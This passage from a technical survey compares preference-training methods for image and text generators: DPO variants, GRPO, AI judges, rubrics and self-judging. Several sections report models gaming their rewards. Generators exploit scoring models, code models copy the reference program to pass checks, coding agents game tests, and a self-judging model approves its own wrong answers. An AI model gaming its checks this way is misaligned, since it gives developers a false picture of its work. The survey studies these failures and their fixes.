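The method assumes that every step toward the preferred picture was better than the matching step toward the other. Yang's team compares this to game-playing programs that treat all the winner's moves as good and all the loser's as bad. The assumption can't hold for every pair. A picture may lose because a late step added a sixth finger, even though its early steps produced the better composition. Over many pairs, steps that don't affect the outcome should appear about equally often in preferred and rejected pictures and largely cancel out, but the method needs more labels to average out the noise.

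The theory also has a gap, which makes the claim that D3PO is equivalent to learning the best reward model first too strong. In DPO, the normalizing factor $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt. In D3PO, the factor cancels at the first step because both pictures start from the same noise. After that, the paths pass through different half-finished pictures, each with its own factor, and the derivation leaves these factors out.

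The memory problem was also less serious than it seemed. The pictures along each path are fixed once the generator has produced them, so the gradient of the whole-path loss is a sum of one gradient per step, all multiplied by the same weight. A developer could compute the weight in one pass without storing gradients, then go through the steps again and add up their gradients one by one. This takes more computing but hardly more memory than a single step.

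### What the D3PO experiments show

Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO with formulas in place of human judges. In one test the picture with the smaller file won, in another the one with the larger file, and in a third the one with the higher score from an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality. D3PO received only the winner of each pair, while competing methods received the exact scores. D3PO improved the three measures nearly as much as the best competing method. This is good evidence that the training method works, but it doesn't test whether a reward model is worth building, because the scores were free and correct by definition.

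The other tests used human labels:

| Goal | Labels collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hands | 1,000 images per epoch for 5 epochs | Clearly more normal hands, though some deformities remained |
| Safe images from suggestive prompts | 1,000 images per epoch for 10 epochs | Consistently safe images |
| Better match to the prompt | Pairs for 4,000 prompts per epoch for 10 epochs | Raters chose D3PO's image 55.7% of the time |

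For the goals of normal hands and safety, people marked only the bad images, and the team treated every unmarked image as better than every marked one from the same prompt. Marking bad images is much quicker than comparing pairs. It also suits a goal like normal hands, which no public reward model measured well at the time.

In the prompt-matching test, raters saw pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion for each of 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's picture 55.7% of the time and a reward-weighted baseline's 18.7%. The original model got 14.7% of the choices, and a version fine-tuned only on the preferred images got 11%.

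The reward-weighted method, which uses a reward model's scores to set how much each training image counts, was a weak baseline. In tests by Xu and colleagues, people preferred it to the original Stable Diffusion only 39.5% of the time. Xu's own method, ReFL, won 58.8% of its comparisons with the original. Because pixels are continuous numbers, ReFL can pass the gradient of the score from the reward model straight into the generator, which text generators don't allow. To save memory, it sends the gradient back through only one randomly chosen late step. D3PO's prompt-matching test didn't include ReFL or any reinforcement learning method, so its large win is weak evidence of how it compares with the best use of a reward model.

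D3PO also saved less than you would expect from the argument for it. Its prompt-matching test used ten epochs of 4,000 pairs, or about 40,000 comparisons, which would cost $4,000 to $26,800 at the earlier prices of $0.10 to $0.67 each. Xu's team reached 63.2% accuracy with 2,000 training prompts, or roughly 31,000 pairs, compared with 65.1% for the full dataset. The labels from D3PO's test would therefore have been enough to train a reward model nearly as accurate as ImageReward.

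D3PO also needed new labels in each of its ten epochs because it learned from pictures the current generator had just made, so image generation and labeling had to alternate. This process improves only one generator, and the developer must collect more labels to improve another. ImageReward and PickScore are free to download, so the teams that built them bore most of the cost. D3PO makes the most sense for a narrow goal that no existing reward model covers.

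### Diffusion-DPO and fixed datasets

Diffusion-DPO, another 2023 method, avoids the repeated labeling. Its developers trained Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image generator, on more than 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*.

According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), D3PO and Diffusion-DPO differ mainly in how they get their noisy pictures. D3PO takes them from the generator's own denoising path, while Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished pictures. Diffusion-DPO therefore doesn't need a record of how a picture was made and can learn from other generators' pictures.

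Training works roughly as follows. The system picks a random step, adds the matching amount of noise to both pictures in a pair, and asks the generator and the reference model to predict that noise. Let $e_\theta(y)$ and $e_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be their squared errors on picture $y$, and let $g(y)=e_{\text{ref}}(y)-e_\theta(y)$ be the generator's improvement over the reference model. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

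where the constant $c$ includes the penalty strength $\beta$. A single random step stands in for the whole path, so memory isn't a problem here either. The method does this by approximating a bound on the picture's probability, since the exact probability is too hard to compute.

As with DPO for text, the loss can fall even while the generator gets worse at denoising both pictures.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compared Diffusion-DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, Stable Diffusion XL's average score from ImageReward, a reward model, rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with fine-tuning and to 0.76 with Diffusion-DPO. A newer direct method reached 0.86. Researchers therefore still use reward models to measure progress, even when they train without one.

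Researchers have since tried to fix the weak points of both methods. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) evaluates individual denoising steps, so it no longer has to assume that the preferred image was better at every step. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) creates preference pairs without raters or a reward model by masking part of the prompt's internal representation, which presumably yields pictures that match the prompt less well. Training on these pairs improved on the original generators in all of the paper's settings, but it can only teach what the masking changes, and the pairs contain no information about people's taste.

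A fixed dataset also becomes outdated as the generator improves. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on pictures from the original generator with DPO on pictures from a version updated every 40 training steps, and the updated version did better. Collecting human labels that often would be impractical, so the paper used a scoring function (PickScore, for the test on human preferences) to pick the best and worst picture in each group.

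### Reinforcement learning returns

Much of the newer work uses reinforcement learning to train image generators to maximize a score. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, adapted GRPO, an algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt.

Both work on flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Training mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction $v=x_1-x_0$. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted directions back to $t=0$.

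The path has no randomness after the starting noise, which is a problem for reinforcement learning because it has to try different actions and compare the results. Liu and colleagues therefore made each step random:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon.$$

The last term adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ with strength $\sigma_t$. The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the original noise. Because $\Delta t$ is negative during generation, the step removes slightly more of this estimated noise to offset the fresh noise. In theory, the distribution of pictures at each stage is then the same as it would be without the fresh noise.

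The algorithm then generates a group of pictures for each prompt, 24 in Liu's experiments, and gives picture $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{average of the group's scores}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's scores}}.$$

It makes the steps that produced pictures with positive advantages more likely and the steps that produced the others less likely. Like D3PO, it gives every step on a path the same credit. Generating so many pictures takes a lot of computation, but Liu's team found that training needed only ten rough steps per picture, compared with 40 in normal use. This made training more than four times as fast with no loss in final reward.

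When all methods used the same scores, Flow-GRPO performed best and the refreshed form of DPO came second, ahead of the other form of DPO, fine-tuning and reward weighting. This comparison favors reinforcement learning over DPO when a developer already has a score. It doesn't show whether training a reward model is better than using human labels directly, because both forms of DPO also relied on the scores.

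*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this approach. Its method trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against HPSv3 and learned faster than Flow-GRPO. On prompts from DrawBench, a standard set, the generator's ImageReward score rose from −0.54 to −0.18. Liu's team had measured 0.87 for the same generator and prompt set before any such training, presumably with different generation settings. A gain from such a low start may not carry over to normal use.

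### How generators exploit image scores

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty. One experiment used PickScore as the reward, and another used GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture has the right objects, colors and positions. They then checked the pictures with other automatic measures.

| Training | GenEval accuracy | Technical image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
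|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval reward, no KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval reward, KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| PickScore reward, no KL penalty | – | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore reward, KL penalty | – | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the GenEval run produced pictures that had the right objects but looked much worse, because the reward didn't measure quality. The PickScore run without a penalty looks fine in the table, but different random starts gave nearly identical pictures in a single style. Scores for individual pictures don't reveal this, since each picture may be good on its own, so a developer has to generate several pictures for the same prompt and compare them.

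In both cases, the KL penalty mostly prevented the damage. Liu's team reports that it worked better than stopping early, since the runs with a penalty eventually reached similar rewards with better pictures. Gao's experiments on text had found little such advantage. The results may differ because the penalty preserves variety, and Gao measured only the gold score, which wouldn't have shown a loss of variety.

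Longer training against other reward models caused more visible failures. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a popular open generator, against HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3. The score kept rising, but around training step 160 the pictures turned garish and oversaturated. Training against another reward model, UnifiedReward, gradually made the pictures unnaturally dark.

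A generator can exploit a reward model without being trained on it. Ma's team repeatedly picked the best picture from a batch, added noise to it and generated a new batch from the result. When they used PickScore to pick the best picture, the pictures became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. Kirstain's team had already noticed that PickScore sometimes gives a higher score to a more attractive picture than to one that matches the prompt better.

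A second reward model may not reveal that a generator has exploited the first. The FLUX generator trained on HPSv2 scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, even though its pictures were oversaturated. The preference models probably all give higher scores to vivid color. The generator's accuracy on GenEval fell from 62.9% to 59.3%. Adding a score for how well the picture matches the prompt reduced the exploitation but didn't end it.

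Wang and colleagues blame what they call an "illusory advantage". GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so a trivial difference, which may be pure error, can produce as strong a training signal as a large one. For example, if four pictures score 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, exactly the same as if they had scored 4, 3, 3 and 2.

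Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a pairwise reward model compare every pair of pictures in a group and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of the new reward model, they also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. They tested the generators on UniGenBench, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each picture meets specific requirements in the prompt.

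| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures, even though the underlying scores were the same, but it added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. The pairwise judge added another 5.1, so most of the measured gain came from a better reward model.

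The team's explanation for the benefit of win rates also seems incomplete. GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too, so four nearly identical pictures still get full-sized advantages if the judge ranks them. Win rates more likely help because they limit the advantage an outlier can get. In a group of eight, a picture that exploits the score and lands far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.6. With win rates and a clear ranking, the top picture gets at most 1.5, however extreme its score.

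The extra comparisons took little time. Scoring a training step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight pictures, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16. A developer who has only a scalar reward model can still convert its scores to win rates with almost no extra computation.

### What developers say they use

*Lens* (2026), which describes a text-to-image foundation model, calls DPO-style methods simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, but its developers chose reinforcement learning. They warn that a model can exploit a poorly designed reward and produce less varied images. Their rewards come from rubrics, which are written criteria for judging a picture. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines such criteria with a preference reward.

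Two projects are too few to show what the whole industry does, but neither relies on a learned preference score alone. That fits the experiments with FLUX, in which several preference models gave high scores to the oversaturated pictures but a check of specific objects and colors did not.

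## Replacing the trained scorer with AI judges, rubrics or automatic checks

A developer can keep the reward but replace the model trained on human comparisons with an existing language model, a list of written criteria or a program that tests the output. Raters no longer have to choose between answers, but someone has to define a good answer in words or code.

### A language model as judge

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential version from Anthropic, used 16 short principles about avoiding harm. A chatbot answered provocative prompts, criticized its own answers according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote them. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites and had it write pairs of answers. Another language model then chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle, and the probabilities it gave to the two answers became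 the label.

This method still trained a reward model, using 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The method removed only the human labels for harm. When the trained chatbot became too accusatory, the team could rewrite the principles, which was cheaper than collecting new labels.

Crowdworkers judged the new chatbot less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. But they had instructions to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, which favored the new chatbot because the older labels had rewarded evasion. The new chatbot could also be overoptimized. After too much training, it answered most hostile prompts with stock reassurance, such as telling people they were valued.

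*RLAIF vs. RLHF* is a more direct test. The researchers trained one reward model on labels from Google's PaLM 2 Large and another on human labels, then trained a small generator against each. Human raters judged the generators' outputs.

| Result according to human raters | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting generator | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to those of the starting generator | 63% | 64% |
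| Answers to risky prompts rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Lambert's estimates for 2026 are under $0.01 for an AI label and $1 or more for a human one.

The same researchers also removed the reward model entirely. During reinforcement learning, an untrained judge rated each output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

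$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y).$$

A judge that gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 therefore produces a score of 7.4. People preferred summaries from a generator trained directly on these scores 60% of the time over those from a generator whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. The researchers suggest that the reward model lost information when it learned from the labels, then became outdated as the generator changed. Reading the probabilities takes about one pass through the judge, so this design needn't use more compute than a scalar reward model of the same size.

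### Agreement with people, and measured biases

PaLM 2 Large agreed with human choices between summaries 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a smaller version and 62.7% for the smallest. Reported agreement between people is 73–77%, but this comparison favors the model because the researchers tested it only on summaries where the human rater had been highly confident. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness. Today's AI judges are much stronger than PaLM 2 and would probably agree with people more often.

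Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias". A judge model tends to be the opposite, making the same mistake on every similar pair, so collecting more of its labels doesn't help.

The order in which two responses are shown affects many AI judges' verdicts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also used both orders, with GPT-4 as the judge, and counted a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. By this rule, 39% of comparisons between two nearly equal models were ties, as were 28% when one model was clearly better.

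**Length** may matter more than position. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. Padding answers without changing their meaning affected the judges even more than changing the order did.

A judge's preference for its **own style** is harder to measure. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to give their own answers higher scores, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model's answers may score higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews work that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favored models from their own family. A developer who trains a generator with a judge from the same family should therefore test the generator with a judge from a different family.

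Generators learn to exploit these biases. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), generators trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word and put several possible replies in parentheses. Adding a reward based on length led to new exploits. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive, and its usage limits too strict, to use as the judge during training.

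### Rubrics

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. For prompt $x$, each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge decides whether output $y$ meets it ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$). The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Some projects allow partial credit. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on writing research reports, gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The team tested the trained model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

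| What the judge received with each answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. This worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts with fixed weights.

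Most of the improvement came from giving the judge information about the particular question. A reference answer alone added 7.8 of the 12 points that separate the unaided judge from the best rubric. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" did poorly in a related test. The difference between human and model rubrics probably means little, because another run with apparently the same setup as the 35.9% result scored 37.2%.

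HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favor generators trained on them. But a related model trained on science questions also scored up to 7% higher (in relative terms) on a multiple-choice test than one trained with an unaided judge. The experiment shows that rubrics improve a judge, but it didn't test whether they beat the usual form of RLHF, because it didn't include a reward model trained on human preferences.

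A rubric can also be wrong. *C2* (2026) classifies the errors in model-written rubrics. Some leave out a key requirement or add irrelevant ones, while others are contradictory, too vague or stricter than the prompt. Even a good rubric depends on the judge applying it fairly. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favor models from their own family when they use rubrics too, although *DR Tulu* argues, plausibly, that concrete criteria reduce judge bias.

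Qualities missing from the rubric earn no points, so they can get worse during training. If a rubric for stories covers only plot and character, for example, a generator can start repeating itself without losing reward. A developer could add a criterion against repetition, but only after noticing the problem.

### Automatic checks

A program can score some outputs without a judge, by matching a known answer or running tests on code.

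*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for avoiding neural reward models when training on reasoning problems. The developers had seen generators exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process. They trained an initial version, R1-Zero, using only rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

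R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its training did little for tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore added a reward model for helpfulness when it trained the finished R1. This reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset.

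Despite these precautions, the reward in one run kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. This reward model had learned from AI judgments, so the weakness isn't specific to human labels. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

That final stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark, from 75.6% to 92.3%, while its score on the mathematics competition rose by less than two points. Preference rewards probably helped with chat, but how much they helped is uncertain. V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model was trained on something close to the test.

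Generative models can also exploit automatic checks. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors and tested whether the code gave the right results. Early models copied the slow reference program, and the copies passed. When a model can't solve a problem without copying, copies may be the only outputs that earn a reward, so training strongly reinforces them. A more capable model still optimized only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones unchanged. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that called the reference library's functions.

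Clear specifications help reduce gaming of automatic checks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents gamed tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, although it included only nine ambiguous problems.

Some questions fall between those that an exact check can score and those that are open-ended, because they have an expected answer that can be worded in many ways. For these, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using a model to decide whether a response matches the expected answer. This is easier than judging quality, but it brings back a scorer that can make mistakes.

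### One medical question scored in different ways

A question from Gunjal's dataset shows what each method can detect. A patient weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40. How much sodium bicarbonate should the patient receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of $40\times65\times0.3=780$ milliequivalents but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too quickly is risky.

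The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining the partial dose, 3 for the steps of the calculation, 3 for using the patient's readings and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. It subtracts 1 for recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk. The judge's column below is a guess.

| Answer | Judge without a reference | Rubric, out of 22 | Exact-answer check |
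|---|---|---:|---|
| Explains everything and recommends 150 | High | 22 | Pass |
| Shows the calculation and readings but recommends all 780 | High, unless the judge recognizes the risk | 7 or 10 | Fail |
| Says only "150" | Low | 5 | Pass |

The check catches the unsafe dose but can't distinguish a careful explanation from a lucky guess. The rubric ranks the best answer first but puts the unsafe one above the terse correct one, because the unsafe answer earns points for its working. It gets either 7 or 10 points, since the criterion for calculation steps also mentions adjusting the dose and a judge could reasonably mark it either way. With the coarser weights that Gunjal's team used in training, this criterion would decide whether the unsafe answer or the terse correct one scored higher. A developer could fix the ranking by giving zero to any answer with an unsafe dose.

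The question also seems to contain a mistake. By a standard formula, the patient's pH of 7.05 and bicarbonate of 5 give a base deficit of about 23, not 40. A doctor who pointed this out and recalculated would lose rubric points for not reaching 780, and might fail the check. A knowledgeable judge without a reference answer could reward the correction, which is an advantage of leaving the judge some freedom.

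AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks do not reliably show which of two correct explanations a worried relative would find clearer. An AI judge can predict the answer, but confirming it requires asking people like that relative.

### Models that judge their own outputs

A generator can also judge its own answers. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the team paired the answer that had the highest average score with the one that had the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then wrote and graded the next batch of answers.

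The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% before self-judging to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, perhaps because a model that can't solve a problem often can't recognize the right solution. The method still used human preferences, because the team kept only grading examples that ranked responses in the same order as people had.

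Self-judging can fail when training runs longer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when its own evaluation approved its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing, as the model learned to write formulaic solutions that its evaluation approved even when they were wrong. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

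*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a similar remedy for a generator scored by a separate judge. The generator, which was trained to simulate software environments, had begun adding praise for its own output to raise its score. The team based part of the reward on exact rules that gave no credit for praise.

*SIGMA* (2026) combines self-judging with rubrics. The model marks each criterion in a separate call, so its verdict on one can't affect the next. It is given only the final answer, not the reasoning that produced it. This should prevent some errors from spreading, but the judge still has the same gaps in knowledge as the generator.

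### Which costs disappear and which move

AI judges remove most of the cost of comparison labels. The 300,000 judgments in the earlier budget would cost about $330 at the $0.0011 that Raghavendra's team paid per GPT-4o label, compared with $30,000 to $201,000 for human labels. The developer also doesn't have to wait for raters and can score new outputs whenever the generator changes.

Using rubrics takes more calls to the judge but is still cheap. Sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts make 320,000 answers. With an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt, marking each criterion separately takes 2.4 million calls, which cost about $2,600 at the same price.

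Writing the rubrics can cost far more. Having experts write all 20,000 would cost $2 million at the $100 per item that Zhu and Kang assume. A model can write them for very little, but Gunjal's best results relied on reference answers from experts or stronger models. A finished rubric can score any number of new answers to its prompt, so it doesn't go out of date as quickly as a comparison. But it stops being useful once every answer meets all its criteria, because every answer then gets the same reward.

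Automatic checks still require people to write problems, known answers and tests, and to close loopholes. They also don't assess how the model reached an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. A developer can therefore use checks for facts and calculations and an AI judge for the rest.

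Human comparisons remain most useful for qualities that people recognize but can't easily define, such as humor, tone and whether a story is worth reading. DeepSeek's developers say that a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks like writing. For these tasks, they used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Rubrics can also depend on human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write criteria that reflect people's choices.

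People also have to check whether the AI judge is right. Comparing its choices with human choices on 1,000 pairs would cost $100 to $670 at the earlier prices, or several thousand dollars with experts. Liu, Shi and Sun describe newer methods that use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels. Simply mixing the two may not be enough, since *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that doing so brought no improvement over human labels alone. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, and expects larger projects to add human data eventually.

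## Comparing the two routes, and what developers use

Most published comparisons of RLHF with DPO favor RLHF, but they usually change other things besides the reward model.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, one that suits both. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to put safety ahead of helpfulness. When they started from a general instruction-following model, the DPO-trained model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and the PPO-trained model 99.5%. When they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the preference data, DPO's rate rose to 71.8% and PPO's barely changed. The poorly matched starting model therefore accounted for more than a third of DPO's deficit.

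Tuning effort matters just as much. The same team's fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with ordinary settings cut this to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the generator raised it to 44.4%.

Both methods should also use the same preference labels. If a team runs PPO with a downloaded reward model trained on millions of pairs, then compares the result with DPO trained on 60,000 pairs, it is mostly comparing datasets. Compute is harder to equalize because PPO requires generating new answers throughout training.

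The most common confusion is between having a reward model and training on fresh outputs.

| Method | Trained reward model | Fresh outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | No | No | Direct |
| DPO on fixed pairs with a reward model's labels | Yes | No | Direct |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | No | Yes | Direct |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning |

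A comparison of the top row with the bottom one changes all three columns, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

### Online and iterative DPO

The middle rows mix the two routes. In online DPO, the current generator writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best and the worst, and the generator trains on that pair with the usual DPO loss. Online DPO repeats this for every batch of prompts, while iterative DPO does it in a few large rounds, which is how the self-judging Llama 2 model was trained. Xu's team also made the latest generator the new reference model after each round, which lets the generator move further from where it started.

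The scorer can be a trained reward model or an AI judge. With a reward model, the developer still needs nearly everything in RLHF except PPO's value function, so the method is "direct" only in its loss.

New outputs can also help without a scorer. Song et al. (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, kept DPO's fixed pairs but used new, unlabeled outputs from the generator to apply the KL penalty. This hybrid outperformed plain DPO. The paper's theory suggests that online methods have the largest advantage when the fixed pairs aren't diverse enough.

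### The studies from 2024

Xu's team compared the methods on Anthropic's public dialogue data, scoring outputs with a reward model that was not used in training. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which adds a learned reward model and fresh outputs, closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. The rest of the gap came from the algorithm and its settings. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat iterative DPO 36% of the time, lost 28% and tied the rest.

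On the safety task, iterative DPO matched PPO's safety after four rounds but remained far less helpful.

The programming results look much worse for direct training. On a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and plain DPO none. But test cases supplied the feedback, so neither PPO nor DPO used a learned reward model. The plain DPO model wrote meaningless snippets of code, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method. In a related test of iterative DPO, the generator often produced no correct answer, so the team substituted solutions from the dataset, and only the incorrect answer in those pairs was newly generated.

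Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on the same labels from five datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO won on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. They also varied the other ingredients one at a time:

| Change | Average score before | Average score after |
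|---|---:|---:|
| Worst of 14 preference datasets to the best, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13-billion to 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| More mathematics and code prompts for PPO | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered about eight times as much as the choice of algorithm. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains AI ratings of separate qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

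PPO's advantage was also uneven. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, almost entirely because of one dataset, which consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. On that dataset, DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

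The larger reward model helped mainly with school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Adding prompts from that benchmark's training set to PPO training raised accuracy to 62%. DPO can't use such prompts until someone supplies answers and labels for them. Ivison and colleagues didn't test DPO with fresh outputs, so their 0.7-point difference combines the effects of the reward model, the sampling and the algorithm.

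In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that the algorithm was the same. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model labeled the fixed pairs in place of human raters. The team trained the generator directly on these pairs in the offline case, and in the online case used them to train a smaller preference model that judged fresh outputs. The generators mostly had 770 million parameters.

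At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The margin was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning can't explain online training's advantage.

In the most informative test, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Although the outputs and the preference model's labels were the same, offline training still did much worse on most of the tasks. So neither the labels nor the wider range of outputs explained the gap on those tasks. The difference was that, in the online run, each pair arrived when the generator was likely to write such answers. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs can be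 slightly out of date.

Better answers didn't solve the problem either. Training on fixed pairs written by the final, much stronger online generator improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs that included at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Developers who can afford only one round of labels therefore have good reason to collect them on the starting model's own outputs.

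The choice of algorithm seems to matter less once both methods use a reward model and fresh outputs. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), three rounds of iterative DPO raised a model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to 33.1%, while the same project's PPO model reached 28.8%. Xu and colleagues found the opposite order.

### Newer tests of the reward model and fresh outputs

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested the method in the second row of the first table, in which a reward model labels fixed pairs. All the methods in the paper started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and the same labeled pairs, and a larger "golden" reward model judged the results.

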